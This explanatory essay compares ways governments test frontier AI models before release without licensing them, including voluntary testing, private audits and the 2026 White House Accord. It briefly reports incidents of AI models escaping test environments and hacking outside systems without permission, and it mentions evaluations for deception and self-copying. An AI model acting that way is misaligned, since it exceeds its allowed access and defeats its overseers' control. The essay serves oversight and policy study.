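# State-Run Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Models Without Licensing

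## What testing without a licence means

Pre-deployment testing means testing an AI model before its developer releases it to the public or to outside customers. Britain and the United States announced public bodies for this work in November 2023. Neither country requires a model to pass a government test before it goes on sale.

When a company is about to release a powerful model, officials want to know what it can do, but they have no legal power to approve or refuse the release. In the United States, the Congressional Research Service noted in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that Congress had enacted no law giving broad regulatory authority over the development or use of AI, though bills now before Congress would change that. Without such a law, officials can still examine the model early, tell the company what they found, and prepare for the release.

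The relevant models are frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time. Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, was a frontier model that by spring 2026 could find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own. A program that only predicts the shapes of proteins doesn't qualify, however accurate it is, because it isn't general-purpose. Last year's frontier model may be an ordinary one this year, and governments have to choose a way to define the category. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 uses a classified threshold of cyber capability.

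In an early example of pre-deployment testing, the U.S. AI Safety Institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 to receive their major new models before and after release. The agreements are described in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency inside the US Commerce Department.

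Much of what testers do with such access is dangerous-capability evaluation, which means finding out whether a model can do, or help a person do, something seriously harmful. They might give the model a replica of a company's network with a known flaw and see whether it breaks in without help. They might check whether its answers would get an untrained person past the hard steps in making a chemical weapon. The British government's first list of priorities, published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), also included a model's ability to deceive its human operators and to copy itself. A positive result shows that the capability exists, but a negative result doesn't prove that it is absent, because a more skilful tester might have got more out of the same model. DSIT conceded from the start that evaluations might miss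 the limits of what a system can do.

### Four arrangements

Governments can combine testing with legal power in four basic ways, which differ in whether the company must hand over the model and who decides on release after testing.

| Arrangement | Must the company submit the model? | If officials do nothing | If the test finds a danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Voluntary testing | No | The company may release | The company may still release |
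| (b) Compulsory testing, result not binding | Yes | The company may release | The company may still release |
| (c) Free release with a stop power | Depends on the law | The company may release | The government may order a halt |
| (d) Licence | Yes | The company may not release | The government may refuse approval |

Heron is an imaginary model that its developer plans to release on 1 June. It can break into a common type of hospital records system without human help, and the developer has not noticed.

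When testing is voluntary, the developer decides whether anyone in government learns this in time. If the company offers Heron to the testers in early May and they find the problem, the company can lawfully fix the model, delay it, or release it on 1 June anyway. If the company doesn't offer Heron for testing, the hospitals learn about the problem at the same time as everyone else.

Compulsory testing rules out that last possibility. The law requires the developer to hand Heron over, say four weeks before release, and punishes a refusal. The testers' report still binds nobody, so the company can go ahead on 1 June if it wants to. But the government gets advance warning, which lets it get the hospitals to patch their systems in May and tell the company bluntly what it thinks of the plan.

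Under a stop power, the developer needs no permission and can release Heron on the planned date unless the government intervenes. To intervene, officials must show, perhaps before a judge, that Heron meets the law's test of danger, and then order the company to hold the model back or withdraw it. If officials are too slow or lack evidence, the release goes ahead.

Under a licence, the same slowness prevents Heron's release. Releasing the model without approval is an offence in itself, so if the developer can't satisfy the officials, 1 June passes without a release. The United States already regulates medical devices this way. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, a comparison of ways of governing AI, Rost (2026) counts more than 1,250 AI-enabled devices that the Food and Drug Administration had authorised for marketing by early 2025. The agency can also recall a device or withdraw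 its authorisation later, so it has a stop power as well as the power to license.

Rost borrows a definition of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens: an overseer must be able to see what the overseen party does, make it justify itself, and impose consequences. Voluntary testing lets a government see what a company does for as long as the company agrees to it. Compulsory testing guarantees that access, and could also make companies justify themselves if the law required them to answer the testers' findings. To impose consequences that do not depend on the company's goodwill or on public embarrassment, a government needs a licensing system or the power to stop a deployment.

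Voluntary and compulsory testing are both clearly testing without licensing, since the company makes the final decision on release. People disagree about the stop power. Some argue that it is not a licence because release is lawful by default and the government carries the burden of showing otherwise. Others argue that it would work like one, because a developer that knows officials can pull its product the day after launch will ask them first, and a letter stating "no objection" then serves as an approval.

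Whether a power to stop a release amounts to a licence depends on how it is drafted. A power that officials can use only after release, on strong evidence and with a judge's agreement, is very different from a licence, but one that lets them freeze a launch on suspicion for as long as they like is a licence in most of the ways that matter to a company. The distinction is harder to maintain for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Because nobody can recall the copies, a stop power that works only after release is close to useless against them. A power that works before release has to rely on early testing and judgement, which brings it closer to a licence.

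### Reporting duties, private audits and standards

A government can learn about a model without testing it by imposing a reporting duty, under which the company runs the tests and passes on the results. For example, President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required frontier developers to share safety test results with the federal government, as Loesel recounts in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (2026). President Trump rescinded that order in January 2025 with Executive Order 14148, according to the GAO, the audit office of Congress. A reporting duty costs the state little, but officials see results only from the tests that the company thought to run.

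In a private audit, an independent firm assesses the developer's models or practices. The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which the heads of the largest American AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026, relies on private audits. The signatories agreed to work with external auditors to assess whether their controls work and whether their models break into systems in ways nobody intended. President Trump called the pact "morally binding". According to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026), the pact names no penalty for a breach, and companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. By contrast, a company does not choose the state tester, and the tester's findings go to the government.

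Standards set in advance how to measure something, or how good a result has to be. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) contrasts AI with carmaking in the United States, where the federal road-safety agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and prescribes national safety standards. Frontier AI has tests but, so far, little agreement on what counts as passing. Testers can report that Heron breaks into hospital systems even if nobody has decided how much hacking ability is too much, so someone else has to decide what to do about the result.

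### The two main testing bodies

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has kept largely the same job through three changes of name. It began as the Foundation Model Taskforce and then became the Frontier AI Taskforce, according to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*. The government made the taskforce permanent as the AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Its first mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. DSIT said that the institute was not a regulator, would not declare any system "safe", and would hold no responsibility for release decisions. techUK (2024), the British technology trade association, likewise told its members that the tests were early warnings and that developers still decided whether to release their models.

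In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that the new name better reflected a focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The founding priorities had also covered biased outputs and effects on democracy, which are not among his examples. The institute now describes its mission as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. One prime minister launched it, a secretary of state renamed it, and in July 2026 another prime minister moved it to the Cabinet Office while breaking up DSIT, a change set out in the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. Because ministers can reshape the institute this easily, it can also gain or lose importance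 quickly.

Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), began as the US AI Safety Institute. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* announced it in November 2023, soon after Executive Order 14110, and placed it within NIST. The institute outlasted the order, and in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI, complaining that others had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". The duties listed in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* changed less than the rhetoric suggested. CAISI would sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity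 and chemical weapons. It would also assess the AI systems of foreign adversaries.

The agency received a third name in the autumn of 2026. President Trump signed an order in September telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and by 12 October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) called the agency the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page repeats the 2025 duties almost word for word, with "SI" replacing "AI", and the agreements with developers are still voluntary.

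Congress funds CAISI but has not written it into law. In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would do so and rename it again, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

### How a voluntary test can become a licence

A company that ignores UK AISI or CAISI breaks no law, but critics of government review worry that testing could become a licence in practice. If every large developer submits its models and the testers usually finish before launch, customers and investors might come to expect a completed test. When the testers are late or dislike what they see, an official might then ask a company to wait, and the company might agree because it sells to the government or needs its help on something else. After this happens a few times, no company would release a model without the government's approval. No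 legislature would have voted for this unwritten licence, and it would have no criteria, deadline or right of appeal, so it may treat companies worse than a statutory licence would.

Critics cite China as an example. In 2022 its government began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms. The 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI then required services with "public opinion properties" or a "capacity for social mobilization" to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms, as Carvao explains in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (2026). Loesel, a policy analyst at the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that registration was meant to be light and to come after release, but that regulators then started withholding approval until a model satisfied them on safety and on conformity with "core socialist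 values". In this account, the way officials ran the registry turned it into a licensing regime.

In May 2026, Loesel wrote against a reported White House plan to give security agencies first access to new models. Loesel argued that if officials can hold up a company's revenue, they can use that leverage to ask for concessions. They might first ask for safeguards against cyber-weapons, and a later administration might ask the company to explain why its model's answers conflict with federal policy.

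The Chinese case supports a narrower conclusion than Loesel draws. China started with compulsory registration rather than voluntary testing. By Loesel's own account, the 2023 rules already required the security assessment before deployment, so part of the tightening came from the rules themselves. Carvao also calls the Chinese system "deeply tied to information control", which is a different purpose from checking whether a model can attack a hospital. The mechanism still carries over, though. If a release has to wait for an office to finish with a filing, the office can in effect veto the release by declining to finish.

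Loesel does not object to testing, and recommends that the government keep using CAISI's voluntary evaluations. Carvao is also broadly in favour, but warns that a safety review can "drift into a licensing regime" where it lacks legal limits, clear standards, deadlines, appeal rights and protection from political interference. To prevent this, Carvao proposes a statute that names the models and risks in scope and sets a timetable. This is probably the right approach, because an informal arrangement has no fixed limits and gives a company under pressure to wait no rule to cite.

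Whether testing is voluntary depends on what happens if the testers have not finished by the planned release date. If the company can release the model anyway without consequences, the testing is still voluntary. If everyone involved knows that the company would not dare, the country has a licence, whatever the documents call it. Outsiders can't easily tell which is true of the American system. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had not published the text.

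## Whether government should test models itself

A government can learn about AI models through reporting duties and private audits, without employing its own testers. Britain and the United States employ testers anyway, and some arguments for doing so are much stronger than others.

### The arguments for public testers

Developers know their models better than anyone else does, but they make money by releasing them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this a structural conflict of interest, because the company that decides whether a model is too risky is also racing to sell it, and its safety staff come under pressure to sign off early. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside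 systems. Developers do sometimes hold back a model despite commercial pressure. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September 2026, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

Honest developers miss problems too, partly because colleagues tend to share assumptions. Brundage and colleagues note that UK AISI and CAISI have both found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. This is decent evidence for outside testing, but it doesn't show that the government has to do it, since a private auditor who didn't depend on the developer's money would meet the same need.

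Governments' classified knowledge is a better reason to involve the state. To judge whether a model's answer would help somebody make a chemical weapon, a tester has to know where people who try usually fail. Governments classify much of that knowledge, along with much of what they know about hostile states' hacking. A tester without a security clearance might not realise that a detailed answer supplies the one piece of information an attacker lacks. Even Brundage and colleagues, who want private firms to do most of the auditing, expect the most demanding audits to need government involvement, partly for access to national security information.

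But this argument covers only a few risks. A tester doesn't need classified files to find out whether a model deletes its users' documents or encourages self-harm, and many excellent hackers work outside government. Officials could also share what they know with security-cleared staff at a private firm or a federally funded research centre. The government would still need its own staff to decide what to share and to understand the results.

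Another argument treats safety information as a public good, meaning that many people can use it at once and its producer can't easily keep it from those who haven't paid. A company that develops and publishes a better way to measure dangerous behaviour bears the whole cost, while its rivals get the method free. Tests also become less useful over time. According to the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning the best models score too highly for the test to tell them apart. Test questions also leak into training data. The report recommends steady funding, outside the frontier companies, for tests with secret and regularly refreshed questions. It also describes a collective action problem in which a company may not want to be the only one to reveal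 how far AI has automated its research, because it fears how competitors and regulators would respond.

Large AI companies can afford to test each of their models. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a basic audit costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000, though with very high uncertainty, and Basu reports that OpenAI was seeking new funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Companies are more likely to underfund shared work, such as developing new test methods and comparing rival models. A government can fund that work through grants to non-profit evaluators, without employing any testers itself. The public-good argument therefore justifies public funding, but it doesn't by itself show that government should run the tests.

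The most persuasive argument for government testing is that it would help in emergencies. In 2026 Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems without permission after reaching the internet from a test environment, and Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents of their own (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded in October by telling companies to report such incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Without its own testers, a government can do little more than read a company's report and decide whether to believe it. Testers can try to reproduce the behaviour and check whether other companies' models do the same.

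Nobody can recruit and train that team in the week when a minister needs an answer. Private auditors might help, but their contracts may forbid them to discuss what they have seen. Even a skilled government team may not get access to the model, because under a voluntary arrangement the company can refuse to hand it over in a crisis, when it has the most to hide. The government's experts would then have to rely on the company's report.

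### Objections to public testing

Government testers have already found important problems in models, and some have had deeper access than most private evaluators, including to a model's written-out reasoning and internal company documents. But governments pay less than AI companies and move more slowly, and Brundage and colleagues argue that most struggle to build and keep the necessary expertise at scale, and to adapt as quickly as models change. This is hard to deny, and it is a strong objection to a state testing every version of every model, though a weaker one to it picking a few kinds of test and doing them well.

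Companies might also capture the testers. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters story, lists AI executives and investors among the largest individual donors in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with President Trump. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave it $25 million. A company unhappy with a test result may therefore have allies among the officials who oversee the testers, though the donations don't show that anyone softened a result.

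Officials might also misuse what they see. They could pass a company's secrets to a favoured rival, or keep a newly found software flaw for their own spies instead of getting it fixed. They could use early access to pressure a company over its model's political answers, which is close to what Loesel fears. Brundage and colleagues say one advantage of private auditing is that it spreads power over AI among several institutions, since governments already control regulation, law enforcement and national security policy. Legal limits on what testers may do with a model would reduce the danger. Using private auditors would reduce it further, but would replace political pressure with commercial pressure.

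False assurance is a more awkward problem because it can arise even when the testers are competent and honest. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for a test that is accurate about what it examined but misleading about the company's overall risk. The company may run a riskier model internally that nobody outside has seen, or change the tested model's tools or filters a week later. Suppose officials test Heron, the imaginary hospital-hacking model, as a plain chatbot in May and find nothing. In June the developer lets it run programs on a network, and now it can break in. Anyone still relying on the May result would underestimate what Heron can do, even though the result was accurate for the chatbot that officials tested.

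Testers can reply by stating which version they tested, how they tested it, and what they did not examine. DSIT took a sensible step in that direction when it refused to declare any system "safe". But caveats have a limited effect. A financial auditor's job is narrower than ruling out fraud, yet Brundage and colleagues describe a persistent public belief that a clean audit means there is none.

### The private alternative

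The main alternative to government testing is auditing by third parties, which *Frontier AI Auditing* set out in January 2026. The paper defines a frontier AI audit as a rigorous third-party check of whether a developer's safety and security claims are true and whether its systems and practices meet the relevant standards. Under this definition, the auditor has deep and secure access to non-public information. The paper's 48 contributors include people from METR and Apollo Research, two evaluators that could expect to win work under such a system.

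Brundage and colleagues expect audits to make models safer, because outsiders find problems and developers prepare more carefully when they know an inspection is coming. They also expect audits to make models easier to buy and insure. A hospital can't investigate an AI company itself, and some insurers exclude harm from AI altogether because they can't estimate the risk. Both could rely on a credible audit.

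The auditors would examine the whole company, whereas a pre-deployment test mostly covers one model. They would look at misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. To do this they would need to know which models the company runs internally, how it uses its computing hardware and who can overrule the safety team. They would review slow-changing things such as safety culture once or twice a year, look again after a major release or incident, and automatically monitor whatever changes fastest. The proposal mainly concerns models whose parameters the developer keeps private.

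How much an audit proves depends on how much the auditors can see. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs.

| Level | Length | Typical access | What it could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Remote use of several model versions, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; hidden systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
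| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial access to model internals; safety documents; past incidents; staff interviews | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any decision | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
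| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several independent teams; unannounced inspections; checks on the hardware | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

An AAL-1 auditor takes most of what the company says on trust. The auditor might honestly report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the model could reliably assist with novel cyber-attacks, even though a better-equipped attacker might still get that help from it. At AAL-2, auditors repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers get. At AAL-3, they can catch most concealment. At AAL-4, they assume the company is actively trying to cheat and use a standard of proof taken from arms control.

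Only the lowest level, AAL-1, existed when the proposal appeared. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. They wanted AAL-1 to become the minimum for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 to be a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if serious investment began soon, but were uncertain about both dates.

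Auditors would need more access than an ordinary customer has. To find out how dangerous a model could be if its protections failed, they would need a copy with its refusals weakened or removed. They would also want to interview staff and see records of computing use, risk assessments and meeting notes. To protect trade secrets, the company could have them work on its premises, as in an embedded assessment, or on monitored devices. If the company refused access without a good reason, the auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

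### Who pays the auditor

In most industries the company under audit pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to keep the client happy. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, where fraud continued despite audits, as warnings of what happens when auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients. The problem looks worse in frontier AI than in ordinary accounting, because only a handful of companies build these models and an auditor who offends one may lose a large part of the market.

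The proposed safeguards include disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditing firms and AI companies. From AAL-3 upwards, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit. This rule is sensible, but it starts at a level that auditors can't yet reach. At AAL-1 and AAL-2, where audits will take place for now, a company may still pay its own auditor. Auditors would depend less on the companies they audit if every developer paid into a common fund and a public body chose the auditor, but somebody would have to make the companies contribute.

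Brundage and colleagues say that a purely private system would be inadequate, and want governments to set minimum standards, supervise auditors and punish negligent ones. They recommend a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the accountants who audit American public companies. This body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. The body would be hard to run without people who know how to test a model, so the private alternative also depends on some public expertise.

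### The White House Accord

The United States took up private auditing in a much looser form on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The leaders were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

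Mascellino describes four undertakings:

1. Internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. These cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and models that hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the controls.
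4. An independent committee of the board to oversee all this work, receive the reports and make sure that the company acts on them.

The accord has no penalty, creates no regulatory requirements and names no enforcer, though according to its text it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Trump talked of appointing about ten people to watch over the effort, and praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing". Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. Amodei told reporters that the mechanism for addressing the risks was "still under discussion".

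The companies have since accepted some deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that they agreed with the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to form internal safety teams, hire external auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. The pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

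Oddly, these deadlines let a company hire its auditor a month before it has to settle the standards the auditor will apply, which are the company's own. The accord also omits the parts of the January proposal that would make an audit hard to fake, such as a stated level of assurance and rules about the auditor's income. It allows a thorough audit, but a careless company could keep its promise by buying a weak one.

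### Which tests need the state

Government testers are hardest to replace when a test depends on classified knowledge. Such tests include serious testing for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons risks, and cyber tests that use intelligence about real targets and attackers. The government also needs to be able to retest a model in an emergency and to repeat some of the private auditors' work to check their results.

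Private auditors are better suited than government to work that requires spending a long time inside a company. They can check whether staff follow the company's own release rules, whether a thief could copy the model's parameters, and whether the product has changed since the last test. They can also examine ordinary reliability and harm to users. None of this requires access to state secrets, and a government that tried to do it all would probably run out of skilled people.

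For Heron, a mixed system might have an accredited auditor, paid from a common fund, follow the developer through the year and confirm that the version being tested is the one that will be released. In early May, a small government team would get the same version and a copy with reduced safeguards, and use what the intelligence services know about real attacks to test the model on a replica of a hospital network. The auditor's full report would go to the public body that oversees auditors, which would repeat a few of the tests. Public grants would pay for new test questions that no developer has seen.

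Splitting the testing between a government team and an auditor can leave some risks untested. The government team may assume that the auditor has checked what Heron can do with new tools, while the auditor assumes that the government handles anything related to hacking. For each risk, the programme's designers should write down which body tests for it and which tests again when the model changes.

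## What public testing in other industries shows

Governments test many other products, often without licensing them. Useful comparisons for AI include car crash ratings, NIST's face recognition tests, the certification of American voting machines, the Pentagon's operational testing of weapons, and Britain's inspection of equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. These programmes differ in who pays, how the testers get the product, and what happens after a bad result.

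### Drug approval as the licensing contrast

An American company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. The company runs and pays for the trials, and the agency's scientists review the data.

Under a 1938 US law, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. This was closer to a power to block sales than to a licence. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that turned out to cause severe birth defects. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for better data, and each request restarted the 60 days until the company gave up. In 1962 Congress changed the law to require companies to show that their drugs work and to get the FDA's explicit approval before selling them.

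Thalidomide stayed off the American market under the weaker rule because one official was stubborn. The stricter rule doesn't depend on a stubborn official, but it also makes patients wait longer for drugs that would help them.

### Car crash ratings

American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. Separately, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) runs the New Car Assessment Program, which began in 1978 and rates cars from one to five stars. GAO's *Vehicle Safety* (2005) explains that the programme ran its frontal and side crash tests 5 miles per hour faster than the legal standards did, to make differences between cars clearer. A car that meets the legal standards can be sold even if it earns only one star.

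The government pays for the tests. NHTSA says it buys the cars from dealerships across the country, so a carmaker can't send in a specially strengthened one. The agency picks models it expects to sell well and models with a new structure or better safety equipment. For model year 2025, it selected 37 vehicles. Together with earlier results for models that hadn't changed much, these tests would provide ratings for about 87% of new vehicles. The star ratings appear on the window sticker, and NHTSA also publishes its procedures and test reports.

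Euro NCAP, the European counterpart, has published ratings since 1997. It is an association of governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups, and carmakers can pay to have their own models tested. On both continents, the consequence of a bad result is that the public can read about it.

GAO found that average star ratings for cars had risen since the American programme began, and concluded that the programme had succeeded in encouraging manufacturers to make safer vehicles. But manufacturers might have learned to pass the test without making cars safer in real crashes, so researchers in Sweden and Australia compared the ratings with actual injuries.

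Lie and Tingvall (2002), in *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?*, studied crashes between two cars. Because both cars go through the same collision, comparing the injuries in each removes much of the effect of crash severity. For severe and fatal injuries, cars with three or four stars were about 30% safer than cars with two stars or no rating. There was no significant difference for minor injuries, and the result didn't necessarily hold for individual car models.

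A later study, *Comparison of Euro NCAP test results with Folksam car model safety ratings* (Lie, Kullgren and Tingvall, 2005), found that the risk of a severe or fatal injury fell by 12% with each star. If that figure compounds, the risk is about a third lower in a five-star car than in a two-star car. The risk of death or long-term disability fell by 7% per star, and the risk of any injury showed no link with the star rating.

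This is good evidence that the ratings reflect real differences in safety. It doesn't show how many lives the ratings saved, because makers might have improved their cars anyway. The American death rate fell from 1.75 to 1.48 per 100 million miles of travel between 1993 and 2003, but GAO reports that the Department of Transportation also credited seat belts, less drink-driving and the compulsory standards. The Swedish findings concern injuries rather than sales, so they don't show whether makers were responding to buyers, bad publicity or the expectation of tougher rules.

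The ratings also became less useful. By 2004 most vehicles got four or five stars, and GAO warned that the tests gave carmakers little reason to improve further and buyers little help in choosing. Meanwhile Americans had bought many more large pickups and sport utility vehicles, which created dangers for people in small cars that the tests didn't fully cover. NHTSA was also raising the speed of the compulsory frontal test to match the rating test, after the voluntary rating had shown what carmakers could achieve.

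### Face recognition software

Testers can buy a car from a dealership, but they need the developer to give them an unreleased AI model. NIST's face recognition tests are closer to the AI case because they also depend on developers handing over their software. Developers submit it voluntarily and pay no fee. NIST runs it on government photographs that the developers never see, then publishes the results for each algorithm by name.

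The best-known of these studies, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), tested whether the software works equally well for everybody. It ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images were American police mugshots, visa and immigration application photos, and pictures of travellers at the border.

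The study counted false positives, in which the software matches photographs of two different people, and false negatives, in which it fails to match two photographs of the same person. The software gives each pair a similarity score and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold. Grother and colleagues used the same threshold for every group, as nearly all real systems do, because adjusting it by group would have hidden some of the differences between groups.

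False positive rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. In the immigration photographs, they were highest for West African, East African and East Asian people and lowest for Eastern Europeans, though some algorithms from China did well on East Asian faces. False positives were more common for women than for men, and for the elderly and children than for middle-aged adults. False negative rates usually varied by a factor of less than three. Some very accurate search algorithms had no detectable difference in false positives between groups, so a careful buyer could find a better product.

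Security Industry Association (2020), a trade body, interpreted the same data more favorably, noting that only four of the 116 algorithms tested on the mugshots had a false match rate above 1% for any group. Both interpretations can be true, because a rate can rise from 1 in 100,000 for one group to 1 in 1,000 for another and stay far below 1%. But over a million comparisons between different people, that increase means 1,000 false matches instead of 10.

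NIST had no power to act on its findings, and agencies could keep using the software. Customs and Border Protection, which uses face recognition at the American border, responded to the study by defending the technology and describing its own steps to make it more reliable, according to HSToday's *CBP Defends Facial Recognition Use After NIST Report Finds Bias in Technology*. The agency could also fairly say that NIST hadn't tested its system. Many of the algorithms in the study were prototypes, and Grother and colleagues advised anyone running a system to measure their own algorithm's accuracy on their own images.

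In NIST's tests, the best face recognition software failed in 4% of searches in 2014 but only 0.2% in 2018. NIST attributed the gain mainly to neural networks, so its tests may have encouraged the progress but probably didn't cause most of it.

NIST extended the method to other kinds of AI in July 2026 with the AI Technology Evaluation, which is separate from CAISI's work on dangerous capabilities. Under the plan in NIST (2026), outside organisations are invited to supply unpublished data and a task, and developers can volunteer models to attempt it. The evaluation data stays out of training sets, and a public leaderboard will show each model's name, its scores and their uncertainty. The programme began with three tests and results from one model. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the first tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

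An official couldn't use the platform to find out whether Heron can break into a hospital's computer systems. NIST takes models first come, first served, so the most dangerous one may never be submitted. NIST's *FAQs* also caution that results on these few tasks shouldn't be expected to hold for new ones, and that a result is not an endorsement. For safety testing, the useful part is the infrastructure, which could hold secret questions about cyber-attacks as easily as pictures of quantum dots.

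### Voting machines

The Help America Vote Act of 2002 created the Election Assistance Commission, a small federal agency that certifies voting machines. The manufacturer pays a private laboratory, accredited by the commission, to test a machine against federal guidelines. The commission then decides whether to certify the machine.

Federal law doesn't require states to buy certified voting machines, but many states have passed their own laws requiring federal certification or at least testing in an accredited laboratory. A manufacturer that skips the process loses those customers, so the voluntary federal scheme has become close to compulsory in much of the country. The Election Assistance Commission can also withdraw a certificate later.

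The value of certification depends on how well the laboratory does its testing. In 2006 the U.S. Election Assistance Commission declined to accredit Ciber, which had tested many of the voting machines then in use, after finding that it hadn't followed its own quality procedures and couldn't show that it had done all the required tests. The following year California's secretary of state, Debra Bowen, asked University of California researchers to attack machines that had passed testing under the older national scheme. They found serious security flaws that years of routine testing had missed in the systems of all three manufacturers they examined. Bowen withdrew the state's approval and let counties use the machines again only under strict conditions.

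When a manufacturer changes the software on a certified voting machine, it must submit the change, and the commission decides whether it is small enough to skip new testing. This keeps the certificate tied to the machine people vote on, but it also gives manufacturers a reason to delay security updates.

### The Pentagon's operational tests

In 1983 Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation because it didn't trust the armed services to judge weapons they badly wanted to buy. The services still run the tests at public expense, using ordinary troops in conditions meant to resemble combat, but the director approves the test plans for major weapons. The manufacturer's staff may take part only in roles they would have in a real war.

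A major weapon can't go into full production until the test is complete and the director has reported to the defence secretary and Congress. The report must cover whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. Officials may approve full production even if the report is damning.

A bad report still makes approval harder to defend. In November 2000 the office found that the V-22 Osprey, a Marine Corps aircraft, was not suitable for operational use, largely because it was unreliable and hard to maintain. The next month a crash killed four Marines, and the Pentagon postponed its decision on full production, which it didn't approve until 2005. The crash probably mattered more than the report, but anyone arguing for approval had to address both.

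The weakness is that the requirement covers only "full production". A manufacturer can build large numbers of a weapon at a "low rate" while testing continues. When the Pentagon approved full production of the F-35 fighter in March 2024, Lockheed Martin had already delivered nearly 1,000 of the jets. A testing law for AI that applied only to "general release" would have the same loophole, because Heron's developer could call its product a preview and let a million people use it.

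The office also depends on officials whom its findings may embarrass. In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered its staff cut by about half. The law still required tests and reports, but the director had far fewer people to check them.

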